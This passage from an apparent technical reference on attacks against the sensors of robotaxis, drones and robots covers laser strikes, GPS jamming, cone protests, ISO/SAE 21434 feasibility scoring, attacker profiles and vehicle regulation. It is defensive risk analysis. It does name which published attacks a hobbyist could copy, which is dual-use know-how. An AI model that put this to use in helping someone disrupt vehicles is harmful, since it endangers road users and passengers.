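| 2017 | 6,754 |
| 2018 | 5,663 |
| 2019 | 6,136 |
| 2020 | 6,852 |
| 2021 | 9,723 |
| 2022 | 9,457 |
| 2023 | 13,304 |
| 2024 | 12,840 |
| 2025 | 10,994 |
| January to July 2026 | 4,470 (24% fewer than in the same months of 2025) |

The FAA attributes the recent decline to pilots' reports and its work with police, but the 2025 count was still nearly twice the 2018 count.

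Many people who point lasers at aircraft seem to have no plan. An FAA investigator describes men in their thirties or forties, often involved with alcohol or drugs, and younger men who have just got a laser pointer and are curious about what it can do. Others have a clear purpose, such as a suspected drug smuggler who tried to distract a police helicopter pilot.

Offenders rarely face consequences. *Aviation Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 27,000 incidents from July 2016 to September 2020. Investigators identified 232 suspects. Federal prosecutors charged 44 people and obtained 40 convictions, and 15 people went to prison for between 3 and 51 months. That is one prison sentence per 1,800 reported incidents, though the figure excludes state prosecutions, and repeat offenders run a higher risk.

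A Phoenix police official told GAO that suspects are hard to find because the strikes usually happen at night, the lasers are small, and the beam travels so far that police have to search a large area. Most suspects they do find had aimed at a police or media helicopter, which can hover and film them.

These records show that a cheap device can become a widespread nuisance even when its user gains nothing and could face five years in prison. They also show that moving targets don't deter people. Pilots landing at Yakima airport in Washington State filed more than 19 reports in the first half of 2026 and said a green light had followed them down, according to KIRO 7's *FBI investigates laser attacks at Yakima airport* (2026).

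A robotaxi is a different target from an aircraft. A laser pointer works on a pilot's eyes without any timing or knowledge of the aircraft, and the cockpit glass scatters the light. The nearest equivalent is shining a pointer at a vehicle's camera, which Petit's team did from up to a metre away. Someone has probably tried this on a robotaxi, but a brief flash in one of its many cameras might have no visible effect. Creating a false object in a LiDAR takes far more preparation. An attacker on the street would also be in view of the robotaxi's cameras, and much closer to it than someone targeting an aircraft from a mile away.

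People often point lasers at aircraft, but GAO knew of no aircraft accident attributed to one. The ten full years in the table total 89,121 strikes, and pilots have reported 337 injuries since 2010, or fewer than four per thousand strikes. A later FAA bulletin gives 322 injuries, although a running total should not fall. Trained pilots can look away or hand over the controls. On the road, police said, an angry driver in California shone a green laser into the eyes of the woman behind him, and she ran into his car.

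### Jammers and false satellite signals

Satellite navigation jammers block the positioning signal with radio noise. Small ones that plug into a car's power socket have sold online for less than 100 dollars. In 2012 a truck driver in New Jersey used one to keep his employer from tracking him, and it interfered with a satellite-based landing system at Newark airport. The US communications regulator proposed fining him 31,875 dollars. Cargo thieves also use jammers to disable the trackers in stolen goods.

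Large-scale spoofing is probably the work of state militaries. OPSGROUP, an association of people who plan and fly international flights, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August. Most of this spoofing occurred near conflict zones. A private person could also spoof signals, as the $223 spoofer that researchers built in 2018 shows, but the great majority of known civilian cases involve jamming.

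The truck driver could use his jammer without understanding satellite navigation because he bought it as a finished product. It solved a problem he had every working day, and it also affected an airport he had no interest in. A device against LiDAR offers few people such a benefit. It would also rarely affect unintended targets, because a laser has to reach one particular sensor, whereas a jammer radiates in all directions.

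### Lasers at protests

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators aimed laser pointers at police officers and at cameras, partly because they feared that facial recognition would identify them. Police treated the pointers as weapons and arrested a student leader who had bought ten of them. Hundreds of people responded by gathering outside the city's space museum and shining lasers at its dome.

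This case is directly relevant to machine perception because the protesters wanted to keep a machine from recognising them. They needed almost no skill, because a surveillance camera stays in one place and dozens of people can aim lasers at it at once. It is unknown how often the lasers prevented an identification. Spoiling a few frames would not help someone whom the camera had recorded clearly a minute earlier.

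In November 2019, protesters in Santiago, Chile, aimed dozens of lasers at a police drone, and videos show it coming down. This may be the closest anyone has come to a successful attack on a working robot's sensors, but no one has publicly established why the drone came down. The light could have disturbed its cameras, or the operator could have landed it after becoming unable to see where it was going.

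### Cones, eggs and bare hands

In 2023 the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel found that a robotaxi stops if someone puts a traffic cone on its bonnet. Its members did this dozens of times in a few months to protest against driverless car testing on the city's streets (KQED, *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, 2023). They wore masks and left on electric bicycles. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) watched them stop three cars in one evening with cones they had picked up in the street. On their most successful night that week, they stopped about ten.

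The effect on the companies was small. The group had seen crews arrive in as little as ten minutes to free a car. Cruise and Waymo together ran about 400 cars at night, so if the group stopped ten cars for 20 minutes each in one hour, the companies would have lost 200 of 24,000 car-minutes of service. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet.

But the group mainly wanted attention, and one of its posts about the cones received 4.6 million views. Several members worked in technology, so they might have been able to learn a more technical attack, but an invisible laser beam would have served them worse because it doesn't make a funny picture. They also tried to avoid cars with passengers, and someone placing a cone can look inside the car first.

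Other people have attacked robotaxis without such restraint. Waymo alleged in a lawsuit that a San Francisco resident slashed tyres on 19 of its cars in three days in June 2024, causing nearly $22,000 in damage (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?*, 2024). During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several Waymos, which analysts valued at $150,000 to $200,000 each (Fortune, 2025).

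A man in Denver stopped Waymos with his own car, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them about 30 times. The vehicles filmed him, but cameras alone did not deter him. Police traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers, but prosecutors declined to charge him because they saw no damage, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Jalopnik puts Waymo's costs at about $2,000 so far, while Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which could total as much as $60,000.

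### The argument from simpler means

These cases support a sceptical view of sensor attacks. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a cone, and someone who wants to damage it can use a brick, a knife or spray paint. None of these requires knowledge of the vehicle's sensors, and the result is much more certain than with a sensor attack. The roadside system that hid a pedestrian from a passing LiDAR cost about 13,700 dollars, including its bench equipment, while someone with a knife caused more than that amount of damage in three days.

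Even crimes against passengers don't seem to require fooling a car's sensors. In 2016 Petit suggested to Business Insider that an attacker could divert a car into a small street to rob its passengers. Robotaxis already stop for anyone who stands close enough. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco delayed a Waymo for six minutes while he punched its windows and shouted at the three people inside, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car drove off when he stepped far enough away.

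The sceptic is right about most attackers on record, who wanted to annoy, protest or destroy. Sensor attacks could still appeal to someone who wants to cause a crash without being present, or to make the crash look like the vehicle's fault. For that person, sensor attacks have four possible advantages over a brick, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-demonstrated advantage of these attacks is distance. Roadside attacks by Sato's and Yan's teams worked on moving cars tens of metres away, but both teams used elaborate equipment on closed or controlled sites. The cheapest attacks often lack this advantage. For example, DolphinAttack's portable device had to be less than throwing distance from a phone.

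An attack with light or sound leaves no object at the scene, but the vehicle may record evidence of it. A flood of laser pulses shows up as noise in the LiDAR's data, and the cameras may capture the person or the device. Few people who aim lasers at aircraft are identified, which suggests that a distant laser is hard to trace, at least at night. Nobody appears to have tested whether investigators could recognise a sensor attack after a crash and find its source. The risk of being traced matters most to an attacker who intends serious harm, because prosecutors would pursue a deliberate crash much harder than minor vandalism such as egg-throwing.

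A laser user can repeat an attack at almost no expense, as the reports from Yakima illustrate. This hardly sets lasers apart from simpler means, since cones are reusable and the man in Denver carried out about 30 attacks with eggs. A roadside laser might affect hundreds of cars in a day, but no experiment has come close to that number, and the cars' operator could pause service on the street after the first few incidents.

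Satellite interference is well established as a way to reach many targets at once, but for the other sensors this is largely theoretical. Sato's device follows one LiDAR at a time. A misleading sign can affect every vulnerable vehicle that passes it, possibly a whole robotaxi fleet, but most published sign attacks failed on the commercial cars Wang tested.

Skill may matter more than any of these advantages. Laser pointers, satellite jammers and speed-gun jammers became common outside research as finished products that anyone can use. No comparable product for deceiving a vehicle's LiDAR seems to be on sale, and few people would have an everyday reason to buy one. But blinding a camera takes only a laser pointer, which many people already own.

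## Scoring how hard an attack is

Car engineers combine obstacles such as time, skill and access into one grade, called the attack feasibility rating. They determine the risk from this grade and the harm the attack could do. The most detailed rating method assigns points to each obstacle and adds them up. The price of the parts has little effect on the grade. It changes most when someone publishes a working attack, because the next person may need days instead of months.

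### Five factors and one sum

The scoring method measures attack potential, the total effort an attack requires. It comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. The vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 includes a version of the method as one of three examples. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the standard's points.

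| Factor | Points for each level |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

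An attack with a sum of 0 to 13 has high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A higher sum means the attack is harder to carry out.

The Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the scheme's handbook for evaluators, explains what each factor covers. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill, for example in electronics, while knowledge of the target means information about one particular product. The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, measured in time or in the number of units they must obtain. Equipment is standard if it is readily available and specialised if an attacker can get it without undue effort. Bespoke equipment may have to be specially made, may be subject to sales controls, or may be very expensive.

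Published versions of the points don't all agree. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for work that takes up to six months, instead of 17. The Common Criteria table assigns 10 points to three months and 17 to six, so 17 is almost certainly right. That table also has steps in between, such as 7 points for two months. The vehicle standard leaves these out, so a project that takes five weeks instead of four gains 13 points, which is more than the whole equipment scale.

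The standard's other two methods are simpler but hardly suit attacks on sensors. One looks only at the attacker's route and rates attacks over a network as high, over a nearby connection as medium, through local access as low, and through physical access as very low. A laser at the roadside fits none of these well, because the attacker neither uses a network nor touches the car. The other method multiplies four numbers from a common scoring system for software flaws:

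*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

These stand for the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. Breier and Hou show that for physical access *V* is 0.2 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. If an assessor treated sensor attacks as physical, both methods would therefore give a laser pointer the same grade as a $13,700 tracking system.

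### Three attacks, each scored twice

The scores below are an illustration made for this reference, not ratings by the researchers, a carmaker or a certifier. Each attack has one score for the team that first developed it and one for someone copying it from the published work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, makes a similar distinction for products such as tachographs and smart meters. Its *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) assigns separate points for "identification", which ends with a step-by-step script, and for "exploitation", in which someone else uses the script, and then adds the two. Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this division.

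The 2015 laboratory rig made a stationary LiDAR detect false walls at chosen distances. Most of the experiments took place over half a year, so elapsed time gets 17 points, although the LiDAR work alone may have taken less. Developing a new attack requires an expert (6). The team used no confidential information (0) and had unlimited access to the sensor on a bench (0). Pulse generators and an oscilloscope are specialised equipment (4). The total is 27, which corresponds to very low attack feasibility.

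Someone copying the attack needs the same instruments but already knows that it works and roughly how. A proficient person (3) might manage it within a month (4), for a total of 11, which is rated high.

Neither score includes the difficulty of reaching a car in traffic. A moderate window of opportunity would raise the copyist's total to 15 (medium), and a difficult one would raise it to 21 (low). Those scores would still assume the rig works on a moving car, which Petit and colleagues did not test.

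The **2025 roadside system** hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a passing car. Sato and colleagues had to develop three subsystems, to find the LiDAR, aim at it and deceive it. The project built on two earlier papers, so more than six months is a reasonable estimate of the time it took (19), and it drew on several kinds of expertise (8). Details of the LiDAR's timing count as public because anyone can buy the same model and measure them (0). The attacker needs a clear view of a car for several seconds from a spot close to the lane, which is a moderate window of opportunity (4). The parts are commodity hardware, but the complete tracking system is purpose-built, so the equipment counts as bespoke (7). The total is 38.

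A copyist could skip the failed designs but would still have to assemble the optics, train the tracking software and make everything work together. Three months (17) and one expert (6) seem plausible, which would bring the total to 34. Both totals mean very low feasibility.

**A printed sign.** The attack is a subtly altered speed-limit sign that one car model misreads. Designing the first one requires a machine-learning expert (6) and is assumed to take a few months of trials (17). The designers of the 2019 signs did not know how the car's software worked (0). Putting up a sign takes a short visit to a public road (1), and the equipment, a computer and a printer, is standard (0). The total is 24, which rates as low.

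The copyist prints the finished pattern. He needs an afternoon (0), no special skill (0) and the same short visit (1), for a total of 1.

| Attack and attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 rig, first team | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| 2015 rig, copyist | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Roadside system, first team | 19 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 38 | Very low |
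| Roadside system, copyist | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34 | Very low |
| Printed sign, first team | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Printed sign, copyist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |

Elapsed time accounts for most of the difference between the first team's score and the copyist's for the 2015 rig (13 of 16 points) and the sign (17 of 23). For the roadside system, time and expertise each account for two of the four points. Equipment adds nothing to the difference in any of the three cases, because the copyist needs the same tools as the first team.

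The equipment factor also has little effect on the grades. If all equipment were free and easy to get, only one of the six grades would change. The first team's score for the 2015 rig would fall from 27 to 23, raising its feasibility grade from very low to low. Equipment can contribute at most 9 of the 57 possible points, so an attack that uses $60 of parts can still have very low feasibility.

The copyist's score for the sign applies only if his target has the same weakness as the original car. Published attacks mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang's team tested. Against most cars, the copyist would have to develop his own pattern. If he could do that at all, his score would return to about 24.

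Other assessors have given printed attacks lower ratings than a copyist's attack would get. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) surveyed published attacks on vehicle cameras and rated them using ISO/SAE 21434. Of four attacks with printed images or stickers, they rated two as low risk and two as medium, largely because the attacker had to know details of the software or have special equipment. They rated one blinding attack as high risk because it needed only standard equipment and little skill. Their feasibility criteria leave out elapsed time, so the ratings don't reflect how much quicker it is to print a finished pattern than to design one.

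### When two assessors disagree

Suppose a second assessor scores someone copying the roadside system and rates every factor one level easier, except knowledge, which is already at its minimum. She thinks he could finish in a month (4), needs only proficient skills (3), has an easy window of opportunity because thousands of cars pass (1), and needs only specialised equipment because he can buy all the parts (4). None of these judgements is unreasonable, but together they lower the total from 34 to 12 and move the same attack from very low to high feasibility.

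Practice in the industry varies too. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, note that it does not specify exactly how to determine the rating. Breier and Hou cite industry authors who found that the points method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Kühr and colleagues, for instance, measure it by the distance between attacker and vehicle. By that measure, a longer-range laser has a better window, even if aiming it from far away is much harder.

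The worked example in the Common Criteria handbook may contain a mistake. A layman with easy access guesses a numerical code in about 42 hours, and the handbook gives this attack 1 point. Its table, however, assigns 1 point for the time and another for easy access, for a total of 2. The handbook may be using "easy" loosely to mean unlimited access. The difference doesn't affect the grade, but it shows that even a simple case leaves room for interpretation.

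Averaging several opinions can help. For *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked attack routes by difficulty. Individuals disagreed somewhat, but the average rankings of different groups were very similar. However, averaging cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share, such as assuming that an attack requires a particular instrument when a cheap substitute exists.

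The factors also depend on each other, so an assessor cannot safely change one without reconsidering the rest. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack on a vehicle's control system that works without confidential design data. The paper reports that not needing this data lowers the score by 13 points and raises feasibility by two grades. Only 7 of those points come from the knowledge factor. Another 3 come from the attacker needing a week instead of a month, and the last 3 from needing proficient rather than expert skills. Both versions of the attack must alter data on one of the vehicle's internal channels, so neither attacks a sensor from outside.

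For sensor attacks, the knowledge factor depends on whose software the attacker targets. The white-box attack by Cao and colleagues on Baidu Apollo scores 0 points because Apollo is open source. The same attack on a robotaxi with secret software could score 7 or 11. Breier and Hou recommend treating information as public unless evidence shows both that the manufacturer controls it and that an attacker could not recover it from a purchased unit.

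### Grades that go out of date

A car can stay on the road for well over a decade, and in that time an attack may go from a research project to published instructions. Breier and Hou calculate how this changes the score of an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a vehicle computer skip a security check on its software. The attack scores 27 for the first attacker, who has to find the right position and timing, and 11 for a follower with unlimited access to the computer. The illustrative scores for the 2015 rig show the same drop, and in both cases the product and the equipment are unchanged.

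Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating such attacks for the follower from the start, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires fresh work. ENISA's guidance partly solves this for attack methods that work on several products. The certifying body decides when the time and expertise spent developing the method stop counting towards the score. After that, the rating covers only the work of adapting the method to the product.

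Selling an attack as a finished product would change its score the most. The roadside system scores 38 for its developers. If a company sold it as a box with an on switch, a layman (0) could learn to use it within a day (0). The window of opportunity would still be moderate (4), and the device would count as specialised equipment (4) if it were hard to find but not restricted. The total would then be 8, which means high feasibility. Satellite jammers are already sold this way.

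Falling prices also make grades obsolete, although more slowly. ENISA notes that tools become cheaper and easier to get, and that its equipment list will need occasional revision. The list classes analogue oscilloscopes as standard equipment and digital ones as specialised, even though hobbyists can now buy simple digital oscilloscopes cheaply. Moving an instrument from specialised to standard removes 4 points. This matters only near a threshold. For example, an attack with 16 points would drop to 12 and go from medium to high.

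An attack can also become less feasible. Someone trying the 2015 attack on a newer LiDAR with random timing or pulse fingerprinting would again have to do original research. A grade therefore applies to one attack on one sensor, and a change to either requires a new assessment.

### Equal scores, unequal threats

Putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet takes no time, skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, only a moment near the car. It scores 1 point, the same as copying a printed sign. Protesters have repeatedly used cones, but there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone outside research using an adversarial sign against a robotaxi. The score measures what an attacker needs, not whether anyone wants to carry out the attack.

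The Common Criteria handbook discusses motivation at length but gives it no points. It treats attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, and says that a strongly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the skills and tools they lack. But it describes motivation as a poor guide to how likely an attack is, except at the extremes. An assessor who wants to include motivation must therefore do so separately, for example by specifying who would gain from stopping a delivery robot or causing a crash.

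Breier and Hou offer a way to compare sophisticated attacks with simpler ones. One route "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same kinds of damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. As long as the easier route exists, the harder one cannot raise the risk of the damage they share. By this rule, a cone makes a laser attack irrelevant if the only damage to consider is a stopped robotaxi. The laser attack still matters if the damage includes a collision with a hidden pedestrian, because a cone cannot cause one. The argument that attackers will use simpler means therefore applies only to damage that the simpler means can cause.

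The basic points method also does not account for how likely an attack is to work. A copied sign that fools one car model in ten scores the same as one that fools them all, and the 0.9 percent chance of harm in the earlier false-pedestrian example would not affect the score. The handbook does allow evaluators to adjust a rating when an attack relies on unlikely chance events.

### Do AI assistants lower the skill barrier?

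Hardware skills are scarce. *Bringing Hardware Security Education to All* (2026) observes that few instructors or recent graduates have them. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) reports interviews with participants in competitions to secure small embedded computers. Some knew that an attacker could in theory make a chip misbehave by disturbing it physically, but didn't know how to do this or prevent it. One also lacked the tools. An AI assistant might explain the method, but it could not supply the tools or practice in using them.

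As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure how much AI assistants help people carry out physical attacks on sensors. The nearest evidence comes from *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), which found that people with little experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. That task was defensive, and all the data was already in digital form.

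In another field close to hardware, AI help now causes problems for competition organisers. *AttackonCTF* (2026) comes from a team that has run 15 contests, with more than 1,600 participants, to find flaws planted in chip designs. Language models are such an effective shortcut that the team developed a way to disguise the designs from the models while keeping them readable for people. But these designs are computer code, which a language model can read directly. A person at the bench has to notice and describe a misaligned lens or an overheating laser before a model can help.

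Language models can also score attacks. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a tool that breaks an attack into steps and scores each on the five factors. A tool may apply the levels more consistently than several people, but its figure for elapsed time is an estimate unless someone has carried out the attack.

The points can be used to calculate where AI help would matter. For someone copying the roadside system, replacing an expert with a proficient person lowers the score by only 3 points, to 31, and feasibility remains very low. If AI also reduced the work from three months to one, the score would fall another 13 points, to 18, and feasibility would be medium. AI might speed up the tracking software and the training of the neural network, but it would help less with assembling the optics or finding a place to test them.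 Copying the printed sign already requires no skill, so AI could help only with designing a new pattern for a car on which the published ones fail. If it reduced that work from a few months to less than one, the score would fall from 24 to 11, and feasibility would rise from low to high even if the task still required an expert.

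## What threat models for vehicles and robots should include

A feasibility rating grades how hard an attack is, but designers still have to decide which attackers each machine must withstand. A passer-by with a laser pointer can do little to a robotaxi with more than a dozen cameras, but he may be able to stop a delivery robot that relies on a few. Regulators leave most of this decision to manufacturers. The binding UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity mentions interference with sensors only in passing. American guidance lists attacks on LiDAR, radar and cameras, but it is voluntary.

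### Four kinds of attacker

The budgets in this table are rough assumptions, and some real attackers will fall between the rows.

| Attacker | Budget | Knowledge | Access | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Under $100 | Nothing about the sensors | A few minutes on the street | Annoy, protest, stop the machine |
| Hobbyist who copies published work | $100 to $3,000 | Basic electronics and programming | The street, and cheap products to practise on | Curiosity, showing off, petty theft |
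| Skilled team | $10,000 to several hundred thousand dollars | Optics, radio and machine learning | Its own copies of the target's sensors, a place to test | Extortion, valuable cargo, a staged accident |
| State | Practically unlimited | Confidential designs as well | Suppliers, firmware, staff | Sabotage, disruption, harm to a particular person |

A passer-by can carry out attacks that need no timing or adjustment, such as shining a laser pointer into a camera from a metre away, sticking tape over a lens, or putting up a misleading sign that someone else designed. The sign works only on vehicles with the matching weakness. A passer-by can also paint extra lines on the road, which Petit and colleagues point out can confuse lane detection, or use anything sold as a finished product, such as a satellite jammer.

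A hobbyist can plausibly repeat published attacks that need only coarse timing and a stationary target. These include rolling-shutter stripes, flashing light against HDR cameras, ultrasonic commands from a few centimetres away and laser commands to a smart speaker. A hobbyist could also use the portable GPS spoofer or repeat the 2015 relay attack on an old LiDAR, and with enough patience might flood the LiDAR of a parked robot with pulses. Flooding the LiDAR of a passing car would require rebuilding a tracking system that nine researchers developed.

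A skilled team could build that system and repeat the green-laser attack on traffic lights, the printed patch that a laser activates, the MadRadar attack and the method that gets past pulse fingerprinting. The main difference from the hobbyist is that the team can develop attacks as well as copy them. When a published attack fails on a newer sensor, the team can buy the sensor and find out why. A firmware update that changes a LiDAR's pulse timing might therefore stop the hobbyist permanently but delay the team by only a few months.

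A state can do all this and can also corrupt a supplier, which is the most realistic way to get malware into a LiDAR. It can send false satellite signals across a whole region. A state might prefer cheap parts even though it doesn't need them, because anybody could have bought them.

An attacker doesn't always have to be at the scene. Petit and colleagues describe a mechanic who attaches a jamming device to a customer's car without the owner's knowledge, and the device then disturbs other vehicles. The device can't follow a target, so it suits crude, short-range interference. But the mechanic may be far away when it disturbs another vehicle, and investigators would first suspect the customer.

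### How the machines differ

The same attacker can be a serious threat to one machine and irrelevant to another.

| Machine | Who can get near it | Speed | Sensors | Supervision | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Anyone, all day | City traffic, sometimes motorway | Many, including several LiDARs; expensive | Remote staff | Blocks a lane, strands passengers |
| Privately owned car | Anyone, and it often stands unattended | Motorway | Cameras, usually radar, sometimes a LiDAR; under strong price pressure | Driver, unless fully automated | Dangerous in a fast lane, but a driver can often continue by hand |
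| Delivery robot | Anyone, within arm's reach | Walking pace | A few cameras and distance sensors; cheap | One remote worker for many robots | Usually harmless, but exposes the cargo |
| Drone | Few people in flight, but many can see it | Often over 50 km/h | Satellite receiver, motion sensors, cameras; light and cheap | Pilot or remote staff | Must hover or land, or it falls |
| Warehouse robot | Staff and contractors | Walking pace or somewhat faster | Safety-certified laser scanners, often thousands of dollars each | Staff on site | Work stops |
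| Humanoid robot | Mostly staff so far | Walking pace | Cameras and motion sensors, sometimes a LiDAR | Staff on site | May fall over if its motors lose power |

Robotaxis have the most sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation system uses 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 LiDARs, so an attacker who blinds one usually leaves others covering the same area. But the cars in a fleet are largely identical, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis in major cities by 2035, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. However, the operator can update the whole fleet at once or withdraw it from a street where something odd is happening.

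A carmaker has less control after the sale and must keep the price down. Khan, Islam and Hasan note that many automated vehicles rely on cameras because cameras cost less than LiDAR and radar. In a car with driver assistance, an alert driver can overrule a false reading, but Petit and colleagues warn that false warnings could distract the driver.

An attacker has plenty of time to work on a delivery robot because he can walk beside it. Since the robot moves slowly, its designers should worry more about theft than collisions. They also need to consider where it stops, since a robot that halts halfway across a road is a hazard.

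Drones need a different threat model from cars. Khan, Islam and Hasan left drones and other general robots out of their survey partly because these machines often have simpler perception systems that rely heavily on motion sensors and satellite positioning. False satellite signals and sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency therefore deserve more attention on a drone than LiDAR spoofing, which may not apply.

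In a warehouse, the attacker is probably an employee or a contractor. If he wants to stop a robot, he can press its emergency stop button, so blinding its scanner gains him little. A humanoid robot needs a different analysis because it has to keep balancing on two legs. Its safe response might be to kneel or sit down, which requires working motion sensors.

### What the rules name and what they imply

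UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a certified cybersecurity management system and to assess each vehicle type before an authority approves it. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle security company VicOne.

Annex 5 of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists nearly 70 examples of threats, most of them to servers, networks, updates and stored data. The three closest to the attacks considered here are false satellite messages, "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", and manipulation of what a sensor measures, for instance with a magnet held near a sensor on the gearbox. The regulation's text doesn't mention LiDAR, cameras or radar.

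The suggested countermeasures fit these threats poorly. For interference with sensors, Annex 5 prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, which can't stop someone from shining a laser at a sensor. For false satellite messages, it requires the vehicle to check that messages are authentic, but ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature to verify. Annex 5 lists the most useful idea, comparing data from different sources, beside entries about tampering with driving records such as mileage.

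In January 2023, SAE International, an engineering association, warned a UN working party that one interpretation of the spoofing examples could restrict vehicle design, according to *UN R155* (2023), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A supplement meant to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing took effect in January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023).

The gaps in Annex 5 matter less because its list isn't meant to be complete. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another countermeasure where the listed one is insufficient. A UN workshop concluded that the annex should not become a checklist (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022)). A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to leave a known attack on a car's LiDAR out of an honest assessment.

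The requirement is weaker in practice, though, because the authority tests only a sample of the manufacturer's security measures before approval and concentrates on risks that the assessment rated high. If the manufacturer gives a laser attack a low rating, the authority may never try one. Reasonable assessors can differ widely in their ratings, so a few points could decide whether anybody outside the company checks the defence. Manufacturers must keep the assessment current and report on new attacks at least once a year, so a newly published experiment should lead them to reconsider the rating.

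The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar, camera blinding, and inputs that make machine-learning software detect things that aren't there. A footnote cites the 2015 paper by Petit and colleagues, so the experiment with 60 dollars' worth of parts has already influenced official advice. But manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance.

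In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, and they don't cover driver assistance. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, another vehicle security company, describes the rules' approach to cybersecurity as consistent with Regulation 155. The rules probably add little on false sensor signals, but they require an automated vehicle to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries at least as well as a competent human driver. After a crash, lawyers could argue over whether an attack that researchers had published years earlier was reasonably foreseeable.

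Changes to Regulation 155 are also under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists proposals from April and May on vehicles that several companies build in stages, separately approved parts, equipment with negligible risk, and dangers from fleet operators. These proposals concern approval procedures and connected systems more than attacks that aim light or sound at a sensor.

Industry standards also treat safety and security separately. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction or an attack, such as low sun blinding a camera. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A laser pointer aimed at the same camera can have a similar physical effect, but it falls under the second standard, and perhaps a different team in the company handles it.

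Safety engineers can accept some failures because they are rare, but that reasoning doesn't apply to attacks. Suppose a certain pattern of reflections makes the software miss a pedestrian once in 100 million kilometres. An attacker who can reproduce the pattern with a lamp can cause the same failure every evening at the same crossing. The safety team may already know about the pattern, so the security team should see the safety team's list of rare failures. Regulation 155 gives some support for this, since a footnote on the expertise of approval authorities names standards for both safety and cybersecurity.

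For robots, the EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. It also requires that external radiation not interfere with a machine's operation. Read broadly, these clauses cover a laser aimed at a robot's LiDAR, but they don't name such an attack. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. It was written for robots in factories and similar workplaces, so it offers limited help with robots that travel among pedestrians.

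Pavement robots also fit poorly into vehicle law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts who reviewed vehicle regulations for automated driving concluded in 2026 that delivery robots might eventually need their own category. For now, robot designers have to combine vehicle and machinery rules with local permits, and decide largely for themselves which sensor attacks to consider.

### What protection costs

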